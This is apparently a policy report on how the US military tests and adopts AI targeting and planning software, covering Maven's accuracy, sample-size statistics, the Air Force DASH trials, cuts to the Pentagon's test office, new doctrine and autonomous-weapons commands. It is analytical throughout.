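A staff often wants planning software to repeat doctrine, since a plan is useless if the units cannot carry it out. But this repetition is most dangerous when the doctrine is unproven. If an army rewrites its manuals around a targeting system and then trains a planning model on those manuals, the model will probably recommend plans that rely on the targeting system. Officers could mistake these recommendations for independent support for the system. Srivatsan proposes three checks, none of which would be expensive to try: asking the software to argue against the commander's preferred plan, comparing systems built on different assumptions, and having the commander state in advance what evidence would show that the plan is wrong.

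### Where learned systems have the advantage

Testers can run software thousands of times without using anything up, which the Navy could not do with its scarce torpedoes. An armed force can keep images from past operations, run each new version of a detector on them, and compare its errors with the old version's before sending the new one to any headquarters. This solves much of the problem with updates, as long as the old images resemble what the sensors record now.

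Software can also record every input, every output and what the operator did next. Payne's games produced about 780,000 words of the models' reasoning, roughly three times the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. Investigators can compare that reasoning with what the models did, though it may not reveal what caused each choice. Such records are valuable when people misremember what was on their screens, as the *Vincennes* tapes showed. A full log of the Chinese ship report would show what the analyst asked and what the chatbot answered.

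Learned systems can also be quicker to correct. Wood and colleagues note that developers can potentially retrain decision-support software as conditions change. If an enemy adopts a new kind of camouflage, they can add examples of it to the training data without redesigning the sensor or the aircraft that carries it. But the retrained model is a new version, so it needs testing on the old cases as well as the new ones. Retraining and testing both require someone to find out what was in each picture, which may mean sending people to look if the target was destroyed.

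## How much testing would establish reliability, and who can do it?

Testers need labelled examples to measure a detector's error rate, and the number needed rises steeply as the tolerable error rate falls. A computer can process thousands of examples quickly, but finding examples the maker has not already used is harder, as is finding an office with enough staff to repeat the test each time the software changes.

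### How many trials?

Suppose a detector errs on a share p of the objects it examines. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true error rate is below p must run enough trials to push that chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed if there are no errors |
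|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the detector makes one mistake, ruling out a 1% error rate takes 473 trials, compared with 299 if it makes none. Showing that a detector is poor takes far fewer trials. If a detector scores 60% on 100 objects, its true score is probably within about 10 percentage points of that.

The formula fails if the trials are not independent. Images from one flight share the same weather, camera and terrain, so a mistake in one tends to recur in the next. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images from each flight and ρ measures how strongly errors on the same flight are correlated. With 100 images from each of 30 flights and a made-up value of 0.2 for ρ, the divisor is 20.8. The 3,000 images are then equivalent to only about 144 independent trials, too few to rule out a 1% error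 rate.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same. An update can change it, and so can moving the detector to a theatre where conditions differ from those in testing. An army that used one detector in three theatres, in summer and winter, would need 299 trials without an error in each of the six sets of conditions, or 1,794 in total, to rule out a 1% error rate in each. If the detector came under the Pentagon's rule that new models should be in service within 30 days of public release, testers would have to complete about 60 trials a day.

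Test results from the old version keep some value after an update, because the update may change only a few answers. Testers can run both versions on stored images and check only the images where the two disagree, since any difference in accuracy must come from those. If the versions disagree on 2% of 10,000 images, testers have 200 to check.

Testing many algorithms and keeping the best also risks selecting some that passed by luck. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven software, reports that more than 1,500 algorithms were cut to two dozen for use in Ukraine. If 1,500 algorithms each had a true error rate of 1%, about 74 would get through 299 trials without a mistake by luck. The selected algorithms therefore need another test on images that weren't used to choose them. According to the review, Maven's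 algorithms struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, points out that Pentagon guidance already requires the government's test images to be independent of the contractor's training data. But Courtney found no joint standard for sample sizes or statistical methods. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force model, its testers would not have to read or accept the Air Force's evidence.

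### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a well-measured error rate can mislead if real targets are rare, as enemy missiles were for the Patriot batteries in 2003. In a hypothetical example, a sensor picks up 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. The detector correctly flags 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. Of the 585 objects it flags, 495 are not targets.

- Real targets flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90
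- Other objects flagged: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495
- Precision: 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

Precision is the share of flagged objects that are targets. This detector's precision is 2 in 13, so 11 of every 13 objects it flags are something else. Its maker could still truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, because the detector classified 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99%.

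Precision therefore depends heavily on the mix of objects in the test. If half of the objects were targets, the same detector would have a precision of about 95%. A buyer who saw only that result would badly overestimate the detector's usefulness over a city, where nearly every vehicle is civilian.

For the detector to reach 90% precision when one object in a hundred is a target, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Demonstrating that rate would take the 2,995 error-free trials in the table, all on objects that are not targets, such as buses and farm vehicles, so a test set made up mostly of tanks would be little help.

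### What is publicly known about Maven's accuracy

The best-known figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report on tests with the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the corps did so 84% of the time. Even if Maven and the analysts were each tested on only 100 objects, a 24-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

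It is much less clear what the figures mean for a headquarters. The summary omits the number and type of objects in the test, the weather, and how long the analysts had. It also gives no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot calculate Maven's precision from it. Software that is right less often than an analyst can still find more targets if it is fast enough to search far more images, but it will also make more mistakes for somebody to catch.

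The 60% figure describes only object recognition, which is one part of the system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the platform's users can check the labels that other Maven software produces. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Comparing the labels with other sources should catch some wrong ones, but there are no public figures on how many.

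The corps was in some ways a good tester. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises served as Maven's operational tests, so ordinary military users tried the system in something like working conditions. But the corps had also helped to develop Maven, which made it less independent than an outside office would be.

In Maven's first field trial, in late 2017, software identified people, cars and types of building in drone video about 60% of the time, according to a Defense One report that UAS Vision reposted. Just over a week and a handful of updates later, it scored about 80%. The initial score matches the 60% in the later test by coincidence. The tasks were different, so the two results do not show that Maven failed to improve over seven years.

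No newer accuracy figure appears to be public. AI has improved since 2024, so a new score would probably be higher, but Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether the gap with human analysts has narrowed. They add that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in the 2026 campaign against Iran were correct. Both are policy analysts who favour rapid adoption but want much more testing. They rely on public information, and the military may hold secret results.

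Casualty records cannot replace testing. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early Maven software reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but the number of strikes it assisted is still classified.

### The Air Force's planning trials

Planning software is harder to score than a detector because a planning problem may have several good answers. In 2025 the US Air Force compared AI planning aids with human staffs in three short experiments called DASH. Breaking Defense reported that the officer in charge said the software's errors in the first experiment were "on par with human error" after a week of coding.

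The second experiment, in July, covered the matching of weapons to targets. Six companies and a military team had two weeks to build their tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that accuracy again matched human performance. (The Department of War is the new name of the Department of Defense.)

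In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

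According to the official account, 70% of the recommendations in one case were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. At 70%, a batch of 6,000 solutions would contain 1,800 bad ones. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need 50 hours to review the batch. In practice a staff would look only at the few the software ranked highest, so the error rate among those is the one to measure.

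The software got its best result in the third experiment, in September. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain typically took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and the Air Force judged 48% of these viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best one scored 97%, according to the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). The organisers saw no hallucinations.

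Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the participants unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting warship, and put them under time pressure. The participants had about 20 pages to read beforehand and worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data. The company that made the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could use them. Henley adds that the simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused problems for the software in the second experiment.

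The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% covers the human plans generally. Henley does not report how many plans the Air Force judged. If the 97% came from 29 good plans out of 30, the true rate could be as low as 83%.

The trial is fairly good evidence that software can handle a lot of unfamiliar information under time pressure better than people can, but weak evidence about an experienced staff doing its normal work. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If software did each of the 13 steps with 97% reliability and errors were independent, only about 67% of plans would be free of faults (0.97¹³).

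### Who does the testing?

The Pentagon's main independent tester is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Its director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The number had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing or been cancelled or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

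Hegseth also ended contractor support, and for about two months the remaining staff had no access to a central store of test data. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office abolished its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies but rebuilt its cyber and space units faster than most others.

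Hegseth explained the cuts in a memo quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he made the wider argument in a speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is a serious argument, because troops who wait years for a useful system may die for lack of it.

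The argument would be more convincing if the Pentagon had shown that the testers were causing the delay. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the congressional armed services committees complained that the Pentagon had given them no analysis to justify the cuts. A report that Congress had ordered on the cuts' effects was already overdue in May. The members also wrote that all of the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell an untested system from one whose test results are classified.

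There is no proof so far that the cuts have let a faulty weapon through. GAO found that some processes had become more efficient. Its warning about undocumented faults rests largely on interviews with the office's staff, who have an interest in a larger office. However, those staff make the specific complaint that they now oversee more programmes, some in fields they do not know.

The Pentagon also has a Responsible AI office to develop its rules and methods for AI assurance. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the office began building clearer testing procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order. They say the department relies on vendors' benchmarks. A vendor knows its product well and can run tests cheaply, but it also chooses what to test and profits from a good score.

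Before software goes onto a military network, it needs security approval, in which officials certify that it will not endanger the network. Courtney says this routinely takes three to six months or longer. The approval does not cover whether the software can recognise a tank, so it does not replace the missing test. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security approval for models that change often, but keep a separate accuracy test that nobody could waive.

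Congress tried to fill some of these gaps in the defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) analyses the act's provisions for three new bodies.

| Body | Deadline to set it up | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Model assessment team (section 1533) | 1 June 2026 | Write a common framework for testing AI models by June 2027 |
| Sandbox task force (section 1534) | 1 April 2026 | Promote isolated environments for trying out AI |
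| AI Futures Steering Committee (section 1535) | 1 April 2026 | Draft policy on advanced AI and report to Congress by 31 January 2027 |

The assessment team matters most for targeting software. The Pentagon must use the team's framework to assess every major AI system by 1 January 2028, but Congress set no minimum level of performance. Basumallik and colleagues also note that "major" covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, so a powerful tool in a small targeting cell might not be assessed. Many of the models in use today will have been replaced by 2028. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (AGORA, 2025) requires the team to set time periods for validating models, which could determine how often the Pentagon must retest them.

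In mid-August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry reported that the Pentagon had missed all three deadlines and set up none of the bodies. In July, Basumallik and colleagues had been more cautious about the steering committee, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce it. No later public account of any of the three bodies appears to have come out by early December, though one may now exist unannounced.

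Outside organisations could do some of the testing. Kane and Chaudhry suggest MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already conduct classified evaluations. They want such centres to compare each new model version with human analysts on classified operational data, much as XVIII Airborne Corps did. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would authorise regional test hubs and a central repository of test assets, including academic facilities. Outside testers would still need access to military images and to people who know what the images show.

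## How has the United States changed its doctrine, forces and command around AI?

The United States spread AI targeting software from one headquarters to many before it began changing its doctrine and organisation to suit it. Project Maven started in 2017 as a small effort to search drone video. By early 2026 every combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in one region or of one kind) had licences for the Maven Smart System. During 2026 the Pentagon told officials to remove obstacles to AI and revised its targeting doctrine, which is now in force. It also announced a new command for autonomous weapons but has not yet set it up.

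### Project Maven and the XVIII Airborne Corps

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 because American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on it at first but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested. Other companies continued the work, and Palantir became the main integrator. The project grew from detectors that label objects into a targeting platform. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, users can identify targets, weigh their options and track the results without switching systems.

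The XVIII Airborne Corps, an army headquarters that commands several divisions, did much to develop working practices around this software. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the corps's first experiment with the platform, in August 2020, did not go especially well. The corps kept using it, with software engineers working alongside soldiers, and by 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting. British scientists and officers had developed the filter room in much the same way.

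The corps's best-known result is that in 2022 about 20 people did targeting work that had taken about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison measures how many people a headquarters needs for a given amount of targeting work, not how many targets either team identified correctly or how many civilians the strikes would have endangered.

The 2003 staff was also running an invasion, while the corps was demonstrating a system, with ordinary computers and data links that had improved for nearly two more decades. The 2003 staff had a harder job, too, if it planned many of its strikes for aircraft. Planning air strikes normally takes 72 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the process significantly more complex than the Army's cycle for artillery and missiles. The figure of 20 probably also leaves out the engineers who built the software and the people who labelled its training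 images.

Some of the saving in staff probably came from ordinary software. Platforms like Maven pass information directly to older systems, which saves people from retyping it and adds little risk of misidentifying a target. But if a smaller staff works the same hours and processes the same number of targets, it has less time for each one.

- 2,000 people: 2,000 × 12 / 1,000 = 24 hours of work per target
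- 20 people: 20 × 12 / 1,000 = 0.24 hours, or about 14 minutes

Fourteen minutes may be enough if the larger staff spent most of its 24 hours copying data between systems. But if it spent much of that time checking what the target was, the smaller staff must either drop most of those checks or leave them to the software.

Faster targeting also puts pressure on the rest of the force. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units will run out of ammunition quickly unless the Army speeds up resupply. They propose similar software for resupply and for shortening the 72-hour air planning cycle, and accept that both uses would bring new risks. One staff's success has already become an argument for reorganising the staffs around it, although nobody has published a newer accuracy figure for Maven than the 60% from 2024.

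### Hegseth's AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo to senior commanders and officials (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and started seven priority projects.

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Fighting | Bring elite units and technology companies together to try new ways of fighting with and against AI |
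| Agent Network | Fighting | Develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Fighting | Improve simulations and produce them faster |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace fixed deterrent postures with changing pressure whose results planners can interpret |
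| GenAI.mil | Administration | Give three million staff access to leading AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Use AI agents for office work |

The Agent Network matters most for targeting. An agent is software that takes a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO, launched the network with Indo-Pacific Command and planned to deploy the first targeting agents within a year. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), the Pentagon plans to add the agents to Maven and other command systems.

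Hegseth also changed how the department adopts AI:

- The CDAO must arrange with suppliers to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, and this ability becomes a main criterion for buying them.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not set by law.
- Every service chief and combatant commander must appoint someone to develop AI and ways of fighting together.
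- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. The board cannot set aside tests that Congress requires, but the department wrote many of its AI rules itself, including Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Congress addressed notification of waivers under that directive in the 2026 defence act, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. There appears to be no public list of what the board has waived.

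Hegseth's justification is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. In terms of the wager used to explain early adoption, he asserts that acting too late would do more harm than a mistaken change, but he does not estimate either harm. He applies the same judgement to software that drafts routine letters and to target identification. It is plausible for the letters, because mistakes in them usually do little harm, but harder to defend for target identification, where a mistake can kill civilians or friendly troops.

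Parts of the strategy address a real problem. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the main obstacle to such software was getting data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Hegseth ordered every service to list its data within 30 days, and anyone who refuses a request from the CDAO must explain why within seven days. He also wants continuous field experiments with feedback from operators within days, which should expose some faults early.

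But Hegseth asks for measurements of deployment speed, usage and "mission impact", not error rates. Usage is weak evidence of reliability. American submarines fired the Mark 14 torpedo in large numbers while it was failing, because most of them had little else to fire.

Hegseth's funding review for exercises also gives commanders a financial reason to avoid practising without AI, though he has not banned it. This could weaken a useful check, because a headquarters that practises without AI keeps its older method in working order and learns how much the software helps. Under Kuo's theory, a failed innovation does so much damage because older methods have been lost.

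The department was already applying its own principles unevenly. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which help to identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps toward following the principles, some projects were at an early stage, and ten projects are too few to represent them all. Still, the principles come from a memo and are not binding, and in February the office that teaches them had filled only three of its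 ten posts.

In March the Pentagon announced in a letter that Maven would become a programme of record, according to GovConWire's *Pentagon to Designate Palantir Maven AI as Program of Record*, which cites Reuters. A programme of record has a regular place in the defence budget, so it is easier to plan around and harder to drop. In August the department appointed a new director to make Maven central to command and control. Vincent reports in *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* that some sources questioned Maven's early impact.

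### The dispute with Anthropic

In the January strategy, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also ordered officials to add, within 180 days, the words "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services. This conflicted with the terms of Anthropic, which was supplying its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks.

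Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercion of a prominent American technology company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products could expose military systems to sabotage or similar threats. A federal court later issued an injunction against the designation, according to Fudan University.

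Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because of concerns about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force, according to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. The company did not refuse all military work, and American forces used its models in operations against Iran. It also had a commercial interest in its reputation as a careful developer.

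The government's main concern was who should decide how the military uses AI. President Trump set out its reasoning in June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He traces military accountability from the democratic process through civilian leaders and commanders to the people who carry out a mission, and wants no company to be able to disable a system that troops depend on. The concern is reasonable, because a commander should not discover in the middle of an operation that a supplier's terms forbid the next step, and because voters cannot remove a company's board as they can a president.

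The two sides were largely arguing about different things. Anthropic could be right that the models are not reliable enough for weapons, and the Pentagon could also be right that elected leaders, not a company, should set limits on the armed forces. An independent test with an agreed pass mark would have addressed Amodei's first objection better than a contract clause could. Allowing every lawful use does not solve the problem, because the lawyers who judge what is lawful may rely on the software.

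By September the department's staff could use models from Google, OpenAI and xAI through GenAI.mil. Having several suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one company's terms but gives it more models to test.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public, and the latest edition outsiders can read is from 2018. Public knowledge of the new edition depends on Bloomberg reporters, who read it and published extracts in June in an article that NDTV republished.

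The most important addition is a chapter on the future of targeting. The Joint Staff, which prepares the doctrine, describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a human initiates actions. It envisions a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

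The change resembles switching a Patriot battery from semi-automatic to automatic mode. The person's job becomes noticing a mistake in time to stop it, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute at most to do so.

The published extracts do not specify which actions the Joint Staff has in mind. "Human monitoring" could describe the use of software that turns a drone's camera towards a suspicious vehicle or opens a target folder for an analyst, which could save time at little risk. It could also describe the use of software that assigns a missile to the vehicle, which would be much closer to an autonomous weapon.

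The Joint Staff also warns that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". In an appendix on automation, it says automated tools do not replace human thinking and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use. It accepts that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Officers may find such warnings hard to apply without knowing how often a system is wrong and when to demand a second source.

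There are also reasonable arguments for using more AI in targeting. The Joint Staff expects software to compare data from several platforms quickly and check whether the sources agree. Some targeting experts hope that automatic checks against public map sites could flag anomalies for a person to review. Flagging anomalies is a good use for imperfect software because an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. Comparing sources helps less if the same model interprets all of them.

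A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". This does not contradict the new chapter, because the official was describing present systems and the chapter concerns future ones. But the official did not say what counts as a critical decision. For example, if software narrows 5,000 possible targets to 50, the commander still decides what to strike, but only after the software has excluded 99% of the choices.

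American doctrine usually focuses on existing capabilities, but the chapter covers systems that forces may adopt later. It may encourage the services to train for and buy action-initiating AI before anyone has shown that it is reliable, although the extracts contain no order for commanders to give up a decision.

The Joint Staff says the revision took several years and drew on exercises and war games, so the new doctrine is not simply a product of Hegseth's strategy. The previous update came out in September 2024, under President Biden. The new edition also gives more attention to reducing civilian harm, though it is unclear whether any of it reflects the war with Iran.

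### NSPM-11 and the autonomous weapons directive

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June, replacing an earlier presidential memorandum on AI and national security. He ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

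Trump also wants AI to be reliable, which he defines as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Engineers use much the same definition, but he set no minimum level of reliability. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to send the White House standard methods for testing AI. Officials review these methods before publication, so the lack of a public version does not prove that the agencies missed the deadline. The administration plans a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money.

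One requirement is that contracts or other measures must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon would then at least know when a supplier was about to replace the version it had tested. But the requirement could also delay a company from switching off a model after finding a dangerous fault.

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The department first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and last revised it in January 2023. The directive bans no particular weapon but requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who led work on the 2023 revision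 as a Pentagon official, told reporters at the time that it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense).

The Pentagon missed the 3 September deadline. It was still revising the directive later that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on one in The Washington Post. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

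Missing the 90-day deadline may be better than meeting it with a poor revision. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon in June to ask whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the danger to American troops. He worried about friendly fire, and about an enemy manipulating a hastily fielded system to cause an incident. Such an incident could lead a host country to restrict American access to its bases or airspace.

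NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Horowitz was less concerned because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. The armed forces have strong reasons to want reliable weapons, but the Navy had the same reasons in 1941 and still went to war with a faulty torpedo.

DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the existing directive or which weapons it has reviewed. This makes it hard to judge how well the directive works. A Senate bill would give legislators some of the missing evidence by requiring the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

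Even a strict new directive on weapon systems might not cover Maven, which only helps people decide how to use weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole sequence of software and equipment that leads to a strike as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated, because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. If the Pentagon adopted the CSIS proposal, targeting software could face formal review before use, whether or not a person approved each strike.

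The government's position in international talks may indicate what it wants from the revision. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports that in September, American and Russian negotiators got requirements removed from draft United Nations rules on autonomous weapons. The removed text required that the weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably" and that a human verify targets selected by AI. This is only weak evidence about the directive, because a government may reject a binding international rule and still keep a similar one at home.

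### New commands and careers

Maven is changing how headquarters work as well as targeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The department is now extending it to supplies, unit readiness and budgets.

With a single system, staff don't have to copy information between several, and different headquarters can work from the same picture. But one fault can also affect many kinds of work at once. If the department has closed the older systems and their users have moved on, going back would be slow. Stanley's imprecise count does not show which systems were replaced or whether any remain available as backups.

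The larger reorganisation concerns drones and other autonomous weapons more than headquarters software, although the two will increasingly work together. On 30 September Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, which would build and supply autonomous systems for all the services. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last added one in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A team called Project Agincourt is planning the new command. National Law Review describes most of the related bodies, which are at very different stages.

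| Body or change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pentagon AI office | Exists. Moved under the research and engineering chief in August 2025 and renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 |
| Portfolio manager for unmanned systems | Exists. Coordinates investment in autonomous systems and recommends where to shift money |
| Project Agincourt | Exists. Planning team that reports directly to Hegseth |
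| Autonomous Warfare Command | Proposed. Due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027 |
| Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command | Proposed. The Senate committee's similar version, in its draft 2027 defence act |
| Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command | Ordered by the acting Army secretary on 1 October 2026 |
| New Army units and wider career fields for autonomous systems | Ordered on the same day |

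Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Project Agincourt's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set a 4 December deadline for telling the services to create robotics career fields. They also want to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of the year and send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027.

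Sources disagree about whether Congress must approve the command. Vincent writes that it needs authorisation in law. National Law Review says the president can create it under an existing statute and notify Congress within 60 days. National Law Review's account is more convincing because it cites the statute. It adds that the Senate would have to confirm the four-star commander, and that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. West and Strasiser write that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

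In an October letter reported in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, West and Strasiser promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and performance in combat to decide which systems to expand and which to drop. This is a better standard than how much a system is used. But West and Strasiser did not say in the letter when operational testing would begin, and the Sparrow missile's record in Vietnam showed the danger of discovering faults in combat that a realistic trial could have found.

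The Senate's version of the command would have its own operational test authority. Testers would work close to the units that use the equipment, and such closeness helped XVIII Airborne Corps improve Maven. But an organisation created to promote autonomous systems would also be judging whether they work. The Bureau of Ordnance was in that position when it designed, tested and defended the Mark 14 torpedo, so an outside office would need to be able to repeat the command's tests.

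Hegseth named the project after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army. Vincent points out that France still won the war.

The Army's orders change force structure the most. Acting Secretary Adam Telle told the service to create autonomous units in aviation, armour, artillery, engineering, supply and training. He also wants it to field autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems faster, by fiscal year 2028, which ends that September. The wider career fields may last longer than any of this equipment. Rosen's theory implies that they may also give officers a reason to defend autonomous systems even if later evidence shows that the systems perform poorly.

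National Law Review's summary of the Army plan lists what the service will add but not what it will give up. The portfolio manager's recommendations on where to shift money should make this clearer. If the Army pays for autonomous units by cutting the crews and equipment it would need if those units failed, it will take the kind of gamble that Kuo describes.

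## What has American combat use shown so far?

The Pentagon's reorganisation rests partly on the belief that AI targeting has been proven in war. American forces have used Project Maven's software in combat since December 2017, and in 2026 they relied on the Maven Smart System in a large air campaign against Iran. Published evidence shows that the software helps a headquarters work fast. There is much less evidence about how often staff identified targets correctly, because the Pentagon publishes counts of targets struck but very little about its mistakes.

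### Operation Epic Fury in numbers

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, according to Sentinel Assam. Defense One (2026) attributes the same figure to statements by American military units, including US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign. NTD's *US Strikes More Than 1,000 Targets in Iran on First Day* (2026) also cites CENTCOM for the figure but gives it as the total for American and Israeli forces together, so the American share may be smaller.

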